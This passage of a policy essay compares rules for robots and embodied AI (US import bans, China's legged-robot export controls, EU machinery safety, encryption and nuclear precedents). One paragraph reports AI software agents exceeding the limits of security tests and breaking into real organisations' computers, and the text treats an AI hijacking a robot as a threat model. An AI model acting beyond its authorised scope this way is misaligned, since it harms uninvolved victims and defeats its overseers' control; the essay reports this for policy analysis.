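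The clearest American rule for civilians is a federal law that, since 2018, has prohibited anyone from operating a drone with a dangerous weapon attached unless the aviation regulator authorises it. Violators can be fined up to $25,000. Flying the armed drone is itself the offence, so prosecutors don't have to wait for an injury or prove whom the owner meant to hurt. But the law applies only to aircraft, so it doesn't cover a legged robot carrying the same weapon.

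An arms treaty can reach criminals indirectly by requiring each member to make the banned acts crimes at home. The landmine treaty does this, and an agreement on autonomous weapons could too. That would matter because the UN human rights office has warned that such weapons could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminal organisations. A ban on certain uses would not cover accidents, because in an accident nobody has put the machine to a forbidden use.

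### The robot makers' pledge

In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree promised not to weaponise their general-purpose mobile robots or help others do so. They also promised to review customers' intended uses where possible. They didn't object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement. Nobody monitors compliance with the pledge, and there is no penalty for breaking it. It also doesn't bind companies that didn't join, such as Ghost Robotics, whose four-legged robot had appeared at an American arms show a year earlier with a rifle on its back.

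No signatory is publicly known to have armed a robot itself. But in 2023, US Marines tested a rocket launcher on a small Unitree robot, and in 2024, Chinese troops on exercise in Cambodia displayed a rifle-carrying robot that looked like a Unitree model. Unitree has denied selling to the Chinese army, which could be true even if the robot was one of its own. Its robots are cheap and widely available, and a company that sells thousands through dealers can't review what every eventual owner plans to do. Unitree may therefore have kept the pledge without preventing others from arming its robots.

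Boston Dynamics has a little more leverage because it sells fewer, more expensive robots and continues to service them. When an art group mounted a paintball gun on one of its Spot robots in 2021, the company objected and said such misuse voids the warranty, which cuts the robot off from repairs and updates. That may deter a factory owner, but a buyer who wants a weapon for one attack doesn't need repairs or updates.

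The company seems to have recognised that its pledge had limits. In 2023, it backed a Massachusetts bill that would have banned making, selling or operating a robot with a weapon mounted on it, with exceptions that included the military and its contractors. Unlike the pledge, the bill would have applied to a person who mounted a weapon on a robot, but it didn't pass in that session.

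## Which precedents do the new rules on robots follow?

In 2026, the United States and China each wrote trade rules specifically for mobile robots. The American rule keeps out new foreign-made models, using a method the US government developed for telecoms equipment. The Chinese rule requires export licences for some robots and robot technology, much like older Western controls on machine tools and drones. Neither rule covers accidents, such as a robot falling on somebody. Those come under product safety law, which has a much longer history.

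### From Huawei to humanoids

The American rule uses the same list as the restriction on foreign drones. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) keeps this "Covered List" under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019. The first entries, in March 2021, named Chinese companies such as Huawei and ZTE. The drone entry of December 2025 was the first to cover a whole category of foreign products, and routers followed in March 2026, according to LexBlog's *FCC Restricts Imports of New Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026).

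On 27 July 2026, a group of agencies convened by the White House sent the FCC a determination about "advanced robotic devices", and the FCC listed them the next day. The agencies gave two reasons, quoted in the FCC's notice (FCC, 2026): foreign-made robots made the country dependent on foreign supply, and their network connections created openings for attack. Foreign intelligence services might use a robot's data to watch Americans, or someone might "remotely commandeer the robots". The law requires the FCC to list whatever the agencies determine to be an unacceptable risk.

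CAICT's *United States*, a summary from a Chinese research institute, gives the rules' definition of a robot. The robot must move over land, work at some distance from its operator and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any base station. It must also have sensors, software for tasks such as navigation or remote control, and a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second. The definition excludes drones, connected cars, medical devices and fixed factory arms.

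A robot's strength does not affect whether the rule covers it. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026), in *准入式贸易管控*, warns that robot vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers could be covered, while a robot strong enough to break down a door would not be if it had no network connection. That makes sense for a rule about spying and hijacking, but the rule does little to stop an owner from using a robot to hurt someone.

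As with drones, the restriction doesn't apply to models that the FCC approved earlier or robots that people already own, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026). It also doesn't affect purchases by the federal government. The manufacturer's nationality makes no difference, so a new German or South Korean model needs an exemption just as a Chinese one does. Han Kun points out that the robot entry, unlike the one for drones, covers only complete devices, although some press reports said the ban extended to components.

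Listing a product normally also restricts changes to approved models, which could have blocked security patches. The FCC therefore waived the restriction for certain software updates until 1 January 2029, but not for hardware changes. The waiver keeps open the update channel because manufacturers use it to repair flaws, although an attacker might also use it to take over a robot.

### What makes a robot American

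The American law firm Thompson Hine (2026) explains that a robot is "foreign-produced" if it fails to qualify as a "domestic end product" under federal purchasing rules. Han Kun describes two main conditions for qualifying. The robot must be manufactured in the United States, and American-made components must account for more than 65 percent of its total component cost. That threshold rises to 75 percent in 2029. The 65 percent threshold is probably the source of the 35 percent limit on foreign components that some reports mention.

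The limit could be hard to meet. If the Morgan Stanley estimate is roughly right, a humanoid's actuators cost about $22,000 when bought from China. A robot that used them would need more than $40,000 worth of American components to pass the 65 percent test, even if every other part were American.

The purchasing rules exempt some ordinary commercial products from the 65 percent cost test, and Han Kun considers it unclear whether the exemption applies here. If it does, the test might matter little for off-the-shelf robots. Companies would still have to manufacture those robots in the United States.

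The test also doesn't cover who writes the software. Under the FCC's earlier rule on routers, design or development abroad could make a product foreign, but for robots only the place of manufacture and the cost of components count. A robot built in Ohio from mostly American parts could therefore be "domestic" even if engineers in another country wrote its control software and sent out its updates.

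Foreign manufacturers can ask the Department of War for a "Conditional Approval". They must disclose their ownership, including any links to foreign governments, and list their parts and suppliers. They also need a plan, with dates and funding, for moving production to the United States. Han Kun sees this as closer to a manufacturing commitment than a purely technical security review. The department has granted approvals in batches since September, according to Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026). Steptoe's *Robotics Proclamation Adds Urgency To FCC Conditional Approval Planning* (2026) notes that some went to companies based in the European Union and Asia.

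A recent drone case shows how a company might try to get around such a rule. Odyssey Robot, registered in Delaware, had told the FCC that it developed and made its drone in California and that a Texas firm, eTak, assembled it. A security researcher accused it of lying. eTak denied doing any business with Odyssey, and Odyssey's own paperwork indicated that the drone was tested in China. On 21 July 2026, the FCC began proceedings to revoke the drone's approval. The approval had rested on the applicant's description of its product, as Toshiba Machine's export licence had in the 1980s.

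### Retaliation, then factory machines

China's commerce ministry accused Washington of misusing national security arguments and called the robot ban unilateral protectionism, according to Dao Insights' *US blocks new foreign-made humanoid robots*. In early August, China followed up with tighter controls on drone-related exports to the United States, measures against several American organisations and a national security investigation into imported printers and copiers, according to a bulletin from Shenzhen's trade promotion centre (2026). China's official product certifiers also stopped commissioning American firms to carry out follow-up factory inspections, so safety certification can evidently be used as leverage in trade disputes too.

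On 28 October, President Trump signed Proclamation 11077, which accepts a Commerce Department finding that imports of robotics, industrial machinery and their parts threaten national security. The proclamation relies on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, as August's drone tariffs did. The Straits Times' *Trump says imported robotics pose national security risks* reports that the investigation behind the finding covered machine tools for cutting and welding, as well as industrial ovens.

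The proclamation imposes no tariffs yet. It orders negotiations with trading partners and a progress report within 180 days, or by about 26 April 2027 according to Mintz. The president may then consider tariffs, quotas or incentives for American production.

According to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Proclamation On Imports Of Robotics, Industrial Machinery* (2026), the Commerce Department reasoned that nearly all modern American defence systems depend on robotics or industrial machinery, that the United States makes less of this equipment than it uses, and that some foreign equipment handles sensitive data. CoCom restricted machine tools to stop an adversary from building better weapons, whereas the new concern is whether the United States could build enough of its own if foreign suppliers stopped selling it the equipment.

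### China's thresholds

China's Announcement No. 63, published on 30 November 2026, takes effect on 29 December. IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology site, reprints the full text. A robot that moves on legs, or on legs with wheels, needs an export licence if it meets any one of the criteria in the table.

| Criterion | Legged robot | Wheel-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Total weight at rated load | At least 80 kg with battery, or 65 kg without | Same |
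| Stable operation | At 55°C or above, or at −30°C or below | Same |
| Communication | Radio set or satellite link | Same |
| Top speed | At least 20 km/h | At least 25 km/h |
| Range | At least 15 km | At least 25 km |
| Jump length | At least 60 cm | At least 100 cm |
| Climbing height | At least 30 cm | At least 80 cm |

Robots with one or two legs are exempt, unless someone could join them together into a controlled robot.

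Joints have a separate entry. A joint needs a licence only if its maker specially designed it for a controlled robot, its maximum torque (turning force) is above 200 newton-metres, and its torque density is above 100 newton-metres per kilogram. A joint that produces 250 newton-metres and weighs 2.2 kilograms has a density of about 114, so it exceeds both limits. If it weighed 3 kilograms, its density would be about 83 and it wouldn't need a licence.

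The second limit picks out joints that are strong for their weight, which matters for a machine that has to carry its own motors. But the manufacturer of the 2.2-kilogram joint could get around the limit by bolting on 300 grams of metal, which would bring the density down to exactly 100. The buyer could then take the metal off, although officials would probably object if they noticed.

The remaining two entries cover software and technology specially designed for "all types" of legged robots, including two-legged ones. The software entry lists:

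- robot operating systems
- simulation systems
- platforms that link robots with local computers and the cloud
- systems for collecting data and training models

The technology entry covers know-how in ten areas: robot arms, dexterous hands, flexible joints, sensors, combining sensor data, control of movement and tasks, decision-making, interaction with people, navigation, and groups of robots working together. Know-how for controlling movement and tasks is exempt if it is for basic research.

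China's new rules take their layout from Western export control lists. Their codes for equipment, software and technology are 2B905, 2D905 and 2E905, and the Western entry for robots is 2B007. The Western entry covers only a few specialised robots, whereas China's criteria are based on how well a robot moves. The American drone rules use flying time in a similar way, and China's criteria could become outdated as those rules did.

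The announcement also doesn't specify how to measure top speed or climbing height. A manufacturer might limit a fast robot to 19 kilometres per hour in software and claim that it needs no licence. That claim would fail if Chinese officials ignore software limits, as missile-control officials do.

Exporters must declare the specifications of robots that come close to a threshold, even if the robots don't need a licence. If customs doubts a declaration, it can hold the shipment and check the claim before the goods leave.

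### Four exports

Suppose a Chinese company wants to export four products, and none of them meets any criterion apart from those mentioned here.

The first is a 50-kilogram four-legged robot that can climb onto a ledge 35 centimetres high. It weighs less than the weight threshold, but it can climb higher than 30 centimetres, and meeting one criterion is enough, so the company needs a licence to export it. If the robot had wheels on its legs, the climbing threshold would be 80 centimetres and the company could export it without a licence.

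The second is a 25-kilogram four-legged robot with a satellite link. It needs a licence too, even though one person could carry it. The company could remove the link before export, but the buyer might fit another after delivery. The other half of this criterion uses the Chinese word *diantai*, which normally means a radio set or station, so the drafters probably meant the kind of radio that soldiers or rescue teams carry. English-language reports describe it simply as "radio", which might seem to include Wi-Fi and therefore almost every robot.

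The third is a 70-kilogram humanoid. It needs no licence under this announcement, provided nobody can assemble it into a controlled robot. The exemption applies even to a humanoid that exceeds a threshold, for example by weighing 90 kilograms or running at 25 kilometres per hour. However, under the end-use control in China's export control law, an exporter that knows, or should know, that an unlisted item could endanger national security or help terrorists still has to apply for a licence.

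The fourth is the software used to train this humanoid. It needs a licence if its makers specially designed it for legged robots, even though the humanoid itself doesn't need one. *China will require licences to export advanced legged robots from December* (Stan, 2026) explains this correctly, but reports that focus on the hardware exemption can easily miss it.

The last two cases raise questions that the announcement doesn't settle. A humanoid can't work without an operating system, and operating systems for legged robots are on the software list. The text has no explicit exception for installed software, though officials presumably don't intend to cancel the humanoid exemption by requiring a licence for the software inside every one. The text also lists systems for training AI models but doesn't mention the trained models, which might count as know-how for controlling movement or making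 decisions. But a company that trained one model to run factory arms, wheeled robots and humanoids could argue that it hadn't specially designed the model for legged robots.

### What a safety certificate covers

Safety certification deals with injuries that trade controls ignore, including those a robot causes when its buyer is honest and nobody has hacked it.

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It replaces a 2006 directive, whose predecessor dates from 1989. Before attaching the CE mark, a manufacturer must identify the hazards a machine could create, including through reasonably foreseeable misuse, remove them where possible, protect people from the rest and document its work. Most manufacturers can do this themselves, but an outside body must be involved if the machine uses "self-evolving" software, based on machine learning, to perform a safety function, such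 as stopping an arm when a person approaches. It is less clear whether an AI model that stopped learning before it left the factory counts as self-evolving.

Some of the requirements suit machines whose behaviour can change after sale. Manufacturers must protect safety-related software against tampering, and the machine must keep a record of new versions for five years after each upload. If a company modifies a machine in a way the manufacturer didn't plan, and the change creates a new hazard that needs new protective measures, the company takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for that change. A warehouse that loaded an unapproved AI model onto its robots might take on these duties.

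The detailed requirements are in technical standards such as ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, which was revised in 2025. The accompanying guidance on contact between robots and people limits the force on different parts of the body, such as about 140 newtons for steady pressure on the chest. A joint at the 200 newton-metre threshold in China's export rule could exert about 500 newtons through a limb 40 centimetres long. Safety standards allow such a joint if the manufacturer limits its force near people, keeps it away from them or stops it in time. China's export rule regulates a similar joint by its destination.

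Cutting the power to a fixed robot arm usually makes it safe, but a humanoid without power may fall over. An international group has been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively. An older standard, ISO 13482, covers robots that care for or assist people, such as a machine that helps someone out of a chair.

China has mostly begun with guidelines. In July 2024, industry organisations in Shanghai asked makers of humanoids to ensure that their robots don't threaten human safety or dignity, and to set up warning and emergency response systems. In 2026, a committee under China's industry ministry published a framework for humanoid standards that covers components, complete robots, and safety and ethics. The framework helps engineers decide which tests they need, but it doesn't certify a robot by itself.

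The table compares how the rules would apply to four kinds of harm.

| Harm | American import rule | Chinese export rule | EU safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot falls on a worker | No effect | No effect | The manufacturer must reduce the risk before sale |
| A foreign manufacturer takes over robots through an update | Blocks most new foreign-made models, but not existing ones | No effect | Requires protection against tampering, but the manufacturer controls genuine updates |
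| An owner mounts a gun on a civilian robot | No effect | May keep some capable models from foreign buyers | The change may bring new legal duties, which a criminal would ignore |
| A foreign army buys robots | No effect | Some models need a licence | Doesn't cover machines specially designed for military use |

Certification is also much easier for rivals to accept than arms inspections. A Chinese manufacturer that wants to sell in Europe has a commercial reason to show that its robot stops when it should, and it doesn't have to let a foreign government inspect its other products. But a certificate provides little reassurance if the manufacturer itself is the threat.

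### Security or protectionism?

The American agencies face a real security problem. A foreign manufacturer could use an ordinary software update to carry out the kind of takeover that Vermeer and colleagues fear, so it is reasonable that the Conditional Approval process includes questions about who controls the manufacturer. Dependence on foreign suppliers can also be dangerous, and Announcement No. 63 has since shown that Beijing is willing to restrict what its robot industry sells abroad.

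Other parts of the American rule fit better with a wish to protect domestic manufacturers. A rule aimed mainly at hijacking would surely include a test of who writes a robot's software, but whether a robot counts as American depends on factories and component costs. As with the drone tariffs, a promise to build an American factory does not make imports more secure. New models from allied countries face the same ban as Chinese ones, and Conventus Law says one purpose of the restrictions is to encourage American manufacturing.

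The exemption for federal purchases is weak evidence of protectionism, though it looks strange in a security rule. The FCC doesn't regulate the government's own radio equipment, so other agencies would have to restrict those purchases.

Protection can also hurt the industry it is supposed to help. American developers of embodied AI rely heavily on Chinese-made robots, according to Caixin's *U.S. Takes Aim at Chinese Robot-Makers With Sweeping Import Ban* (2026). They can still buy approved models but may lose access to the next generation. An American maker of complete robots might welcome that, but a software company that needs cheap robots for its experiments probably wouldn't.

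The October proclamation barely separates industrial policy from security. Legal 500's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics And Industrial Machinery* (2026) reports its finding that the country "lacks the capacity to satisfy the need" from domestic sources. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Unmanned Aircraft Systems Components* (2026), which introduced the drone tariffs, noted that the law behind the proclamation also treats economic welfare as closely related to national security. A president can therefore defend an industrial policy as a security measure without claiming that any particular robot is dangerous.

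China says its rule covers the listed items because they have military uses, such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal. The hardware thresholds fit that explanation fairly well, since robots that can cross rough ground, work in extreme temperatures and communicate by satellite are more useful to an army than small research models. The ministry has also promised to approve applications that meet its requirements, according to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026).

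The humanoid exemption is harder to judge. The news agency AP attributes it to humanoids' limited military potential, and an analyst it interviewed considers four-legged and wheel-legged robots more mobile and stable outdoors. But Rediff's *China Imposes Export Controls On Walking Robots* (2026) cites the Chinese military expert Song Zhongping, who argues that humanoids could carry supplies in battle or become lethal weapons. If he is right, China has exempted robots it may eventually want to control. The exemption also protects a growing export business.

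The software and technology entries look more like an attempt to keep China's industrial lead. A foreign buyer can get a finished humanoid without a licence but may need one for the software and technology to develop a competing robot. A security argument also supports this, much like the one for the missile regime's ban on exporting factories for the largest drones. But that regime restricts the drones themselves almost as strictly, whereas China allows finished humanoids to be exported without a licence. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AP that the rule seems to balance ordinary sales against control of high-performance robots, core components and software.

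The immediate commercial effect may be small. UBTech said the rule had no direct impact on its business so far, and many of Unitree's four-legged robots are probably too light and basic to need a licence. But investors were more worried, and shares in Unitree, which earns more than 40 percent of its revenue abroad, fell by over 8 percent the next day.

The American and Chinese rules could also conflict. A Chinese humanoid maker that wants Conditional Approval has to plan for production in the United States. Equipping an American factory would probably mean sending it know-how about hands, sensors or movement control, which will need a Chinese licence from 29 December. Even the application could cause problems, and Han Kun advises companies to check whether Chinese law allows them to disclose the supply chain details that Washington requests.

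## Where do the analogies with embodied AI break down?

An export licence describes a machine as it was when it left the factory. Older control regimes mostly relied on that description staying roughly accurate, and on some person being responsible for whatever happened next. Robots that run on general AI models weaken both assumptions, and a few others, though often less than it first appears.

### Upgrades after the sale

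Officials have long known that a buyer might convert a civilian product to military use. The Boeing 707 was a mainstay of the world's airlines in the 1960s and 1970s, and its military derivatives served as tankers, cargo planes and intelligence aircraft. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) reports that the US government recognised this risk but allowed exports of civilian aircraft as a business necessity. The government judged sales by how the manufacturer had configured the aircraft and who was buying it.

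Turning an airliner into a tanker takes a hangar and skilled workers, who have to convert each aircraft separately, but a robot maker could convert every robot it has sold by sending them all one file. Other governments would get almost no warning, and customs officers would have nothing to inspect because only data would cross the border.

Regulators can partly solve this by rating a robot on what its body could do with any software, as missile-control officials do with drones. The rating has to be based on the worst case, because small changes in software can have large physical effects. A robot's kinetic energy, for example, increases with the square of its speed. A 70-kilogram humanoid walking at 1.5 metres per second carries about 79 joules. If an update lets it run three times as fast on the same legs, it carries about 709 joules, nine times as much.

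Other abilities are harder to judge from the hardware. Under China's Announcement No. 63, a four-legged robot that can climb 28 centimetres may need no licence, but better balancing software might let it climb past the 30-centimetre threshold with the same legs. Measuring a robot's motors would not show whether it can recognise a particular person or coordinate with 50 other robots.

Vermeer and colleagues suggest borrowing cybersecurity's rule of least functionality. A robot would get only the strength, sensors and computing power that its job requires, and a manufacturer would have to justify anything extra. This would limit what a later update could make the robot do. The rule suits a floor cleaner, but it conflicts with the main reason for buying a humanoid, which is that it can do jobs the owner hasn't yet foreseen. A network link could also supply computing power that the robot's own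 hardware lacks.

In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, Liu (2026) expects that improvements could eventually spread through software faster than regulators can adjust. But Liu also lists factors that slow the adoption of robots, including cost, safety certification, maintenance and the work of fitting them into each site. These factors slow a factory much more than a criminal, who has no reason to get a certificate or redesign a production line.

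Software updates also give regulators a remedy they never had with older technologies. A country that regretted selling a centrifuge couldn't remotely reduce its ability to enrich uranium. A robot maker that discovers a dangerous flaw can correct it in thousands of machines overnight, if their owners allow the update.

### When code was a munition

Nuclear material accounting works because nobody can duplicate plutonium. Anyone who has an AI model's file can copy it at almost no cost, and the owner still has the original. Governments have tried before to restrict exports of something similarly easy to copy.

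After the Second World War, the United States classified all encryption equipment as a munition, because almost all its buyers were military. The classification still applied when banks and computer companies began to need encryption. Each export required an individual licence that named the final customer, which was awkward for companies that sold through several layers of resellers.

Officials tried to separate civilian encryption from military encryption by strength, much as a law might separate hunting rifles from artillery by calibre. Diffie and Landau argue that this made little sense, because a system good enough to protect a billion-dollar bank transfer is also good enough for a top-secret message. Even so, in 1992 the government agreed to quick approval for certain products with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a personal computer of the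 time could try them all in a month or so. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the same computer would have needed more than 5,000 years for a 56-bit key. But in 1998, a purpose-built machine found a 56-bit key in less than three days.

Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote a free email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy, with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated for over a year, then dropped the case without explanation. MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that a computer could easily scan, and the government didn't try to stop it. Courts disagreed about whether such code counted as protected speech. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the outcome generally depended on whether judges saw the code as mainly expressive or mainly functional.

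In January 2000, the government dropped most of the controls. Companies could export mass-market encryption with keys of any length after a review, and publicly available source code got an exception.

Diffie and Landau nonetheless call the controls remarkably effective at reducing the use of encryption, including inside the United States. American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad and didn't want to produce two versions of everything, so they often sold the weaker version at home too. The controls didn't stop a determined programmer, but they left millions of ordinary users with poorer security. A badly designed control on robot software could also weaken users' security, and robots need strong encryption to keep hijackers out.

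### Does a body slow down a copied model?

Some AI models for robots are already publicly available. Perlo and colleagues mention resources released by Unitree and by Physical Intelligence, an American company. In February 2025, Physical Intelligence published the weights of π0, a model that controls robot arms. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. π0 has about 3.3 billion, so at two bytes each they would take up less than 7 gigabytes and fit on a cheap memory stick. The company reported that 1 to 20 hours of data was enough to adapt the model to various new tasks.

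Governments have more power over a model that stays on its developer's computers. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the American AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a suspected jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the order also covered the company's foreign employees. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. It argued that the suspected jailbreak was narrow and that other public models could find the same software flaws without one.

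The next day, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model and advertised that customers could run it on their own hardware. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) presents this as a reply to the American order. Z.ai can't have trained the model overnight, so the order could have affected only the timing and the marketing. Still, customers who feared losing access had an alternative. In July, another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released the weights of Kimi K3. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that independent measurements put Kimi K3 within one generation of the best American models.

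The US government lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models on 30 June, after the company agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). No government can get such promises from everyone who has downloaded an open model. A US rule of January 2025 would have controlled the weights of certain closed models, but the essay *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that the rule excluded published weights. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce it.

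Hardware limits what someone can do with a copied robot model. A gang that owns ten robots can't get an eleventh by copying the model. Adapting the model to a different robot body also takes data and practice.

Encryption software also needed hardware, but it spread easily in the 1990s partly because tens of millions of people already owned a computer that could run it. Robots are still scarce by comparison. If they become as common as computers were then, the need for a robot body will do much less to slow the spread of a copied AI model. Hijackers don't have to buy robots if they can find ones with an exploitable flaw.

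Controls on hardware may therefore be more useful while robots are rare. An article in Just Security makes a similar distinction for AI in general: export controls still impose costs and delays on makers of advanced chips, but they can't contain openly released models.

### Harm that nobody intended

Officials who apply export controls, nuclear safeguards or the chemical weapons ban mostly look for somebody with a bad purpose, so an honest company whose robot crushes a worker would pass all their checks.

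During 2025 and 2026, AI developers and outside testers repeatedly reported that software agents, AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had done things nobody asked for. In some of the 2026 cases, agents went beyond the limits of a security test and broke into real organisations' computers. Testers had told at least some of these agents to hack something, but no human had chosen those victims, and a check on the testers' intentions would have found nothing wrong.

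There is much less evidence on robots. Perlo and colleagues cite several reports that industrial injuries rose after companies introduced AI-controlled robots. This is worrying, but it doesn't show that the robots disobeyed anyone, because injuries can also rise when robots make people work faster or bring them closer to moving machinery. Faulty parts, poor perception and badly specified goals can explain most robot accidents, and there seems to be no well-documented case of a robot seriously injuring someone while pursuing its own plan.

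The two kinds of evidence could become connected, since an agent that can break into an office computer might also break into a robot's. Vermeer and colleagues list an AI system acting against human wishes as a possible hijacker. The software evidence makes that a little less speculative than when they wrote in 2025, but an AI hijacking a robot remains hypothetical.

Regulators of nuclear power and aviation have dealt with unintended harm for decades. Nuclear safety rules are meant to prevent accidents at plants whose operators mean well, whereas safeguards are meant to detect governments that divert nuclear material. People who dismiss the nuclear precedent often have only the safeguards in mind. Hatz found a newer group of studies that draw on the safety rules, and describes these studies as quite optimistic.

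One proposal is affirmative safety, under which a developer must show that its system keeps certain risks below a preset limit. For a robot, this could take a lot of testing. Suppose serious failures happen at random, at a rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT). To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one per million hours, a company needs about 3 million hours without a serious failure. A thousand robots running day and night would take 125 days.

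That is feasible for a large manufacturer, but a major update to the AI model would restart the count, because the old hours came from different software. A manufacturer that updated the model every month would never reach the target. It would have to update less often, accept a weaker guarantee or find evidence other than running hours, such as tests designed to provoke failures. The calculation also assumes that the test hours resemble normal use. A robot that has worked safely in a warehouse for 3 million hours hasn't shown much about how it would behave in a kindergarten.

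Liability law may transfer more easily. Special rules for nuclear power usually make the operator liable for an accident, cap how much it owes, and require insurance or a government guarantee. An injured person can claim from the operator without proving which supplier made the mistake. A similar rule would help someone hurt by a robot with a Chinese body, an American chip and a model from a third company. The cap is harder to defend because victims or taxpayers bear any losses above it.

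Aviation authorities also collect reports of near misses so they can correct a problem before it kills anyone. Hatz cites a proposal for AI developers to decide in advance which events they must report. This should be easier for robots than for chatbots, because physical failures, such as a humanoid falling down the stairs, are harder to dispute.

### A supplier outside the club

Groups of exporting countries can restrict a technology only if they make most of it. Western countries and Japan dominated the trade in advanced machine tools during the Cold War, but Chinese companies now make the great majority of humanoid and four-legged robots. China is also the largest customer for factory robots. Liu reports that it installed 295,045 in 2024, or 54 percent of the world total.

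China first encountered the Western export control system as a target. After it entered the Korean War, the United States and its allies set up ChinCom, a sister committee to CoCom, with a stricter embargo that ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* describes as punitive. China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, but it still doesn't belong to the Missile Technology Control Regime or the Wassenaar Arrangement. A threshold for robots agreed only by Wassenaar's members would therefore leave out China, which makes most of the robots.

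The Nuclear Suppliers Group shows that rivals can cooperate on export controls. The Soviet Union took part from the first meetings in 1975, while CoCom was restricting Western sales to it. Both superpowers feared that more countries would acquire nuclear weapons. Washington and Beijing could develop a similar fear of armed groups with robots, but each currently seems more worried about the other.

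Some Americans doubt that Beijing would accept any restraint on its technology industry. Graylin and Rosenwasser reply that over 700 generative AI models had gone through China's mandatory security assessment and filing by the end of 2025. Those reviews show that Beijing is willing to regulate AI companies, but they are partly about political content, so they provide little evidence of whether it would coordinate exports. Announcement No. 63 is better evidence because it creates a working licence system for robots.

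The Chinese system has no link to the others. Members of the older groups tell one another about licences they have refused, which makes it harder for a rejected buyer to buy from another country. Nothing comparable seems to exist for robots. Cooperation on accidents might be an easier start. Hatz summarises a study of American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, which found that sharing complex safety technology takes a lot of trust because each side risks exposing sensitive information. Exchanging accident reports or methods for testing a robot's emergency stop would expose much less than sharing its control software.

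China's wish to lead in robotics doesn't rule out cooperation either. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?*, the historian Röhrlich describes how President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA partly to promote nuclear technology and shape the new world order. The agency became useful despite those motives.

### Inspectors in the kitchen

Inspectors at a nuclear plant see fuel, pipes and people at work, but inspectors who examine a household robot's records might see somebody undressing, learn what medicines they take or hear them argue with their children. Perlo and colleagues note that a robot could also infer people's preferences, and cite research in which commercial robots disclosed proprietary information in response to simple prompts.

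In a warehouse, a robot's recordings would show how fast each worker moves and how often they rest, which an employer or a government might want for other reasons.

Courts would limit inspections inside homes. In 1967, the US Supreme Court ruled that a housing inspector needed a warrant to enter a home if the occupant refused. The court allowed warrants for area-wide inspections without suspicion of any particular household, so routine home inspections would be possible. But getting a warrant for every robot owner who refused would be slow, and most people would probably hate the inspections.

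Regulators could avoid most of this by inspecting factories, dealers and repair shops instead. They could also check software remotely using a hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. A secure chip in the robot could sign the hash of the robot's current software and send it to a regulator, who would compare it with a list of approved versions. The regulator would learn which software the robot was running but nothing about the household.

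This only works if the chip is trustworthy and somebody has tested the approved version properly. It also suits a robot that gets occasional updates much better than one that keeps learning in its owner's home, because the hash would change whenever the robot learned something.

Some other safety measures would reduce privacy. Vermeer and colleagues suggest that robots could broadcast their location and status to people, other robots and authorised controllers nearby. This is sensible for a delivery robot on a pavement, but a burglar could use the broadcast from a home robot to learn that there is an expensive machine inside. Relocation detection, which stops a machine tool when someone moves it, reveals only that the tool has moved, but a robot that has to stay within a boundary needs to track its own location.

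Governments may not need recordings to answer broader questions about how robots affect work. Liu proposes standardised reports on where companies use robots and which tasks the robots take over. A company could report that ten robots now carry boxes in its warehouse, and it would not have to hand over footage of the people beside them.

### The argument about analogies

The director of the CIA compared the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons on the day Washington lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models, according to Sobhan. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, warns that such comparisons can encourage the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous.

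AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons to reject the nuclear analogy:

- AI has far more uses. Nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy, and its most important geopolitical use is still the bomb.
- AI has no input that a group of countries can withhold as they withhold plutonium and enriched uranium. Smugglers have moved advanced chips to China despite export controls, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.
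- Even one old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue that work on an "IAEA for AI" takes time away from more practical solutions. They prefer to learn from bodies that set standards for widely available technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Hatz counts them among the critics who also stress the role of private companies and other non-state groups in developing AI.

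Hatz accepts most of these differences but thinks the critics expect the wrong thing from history. In the 43 works she reviewed, researchers often used nuclear history in ways that don't require AI to resemble a bomb. Some borrowed concepts, including one group that combined theories of arms races and patent races and found that investment in safety can increase risk if it encourages companies to release immature systems sooner. Others drew warnings. Soviet spies got through the security around the wartime bomb programme, so one author argues against postponing AI safety research and relying on secrecy to provide time for it later. Still others used the 1946 plans to show that governments once seriously discussed ideas as radical as international ownership of a technology.

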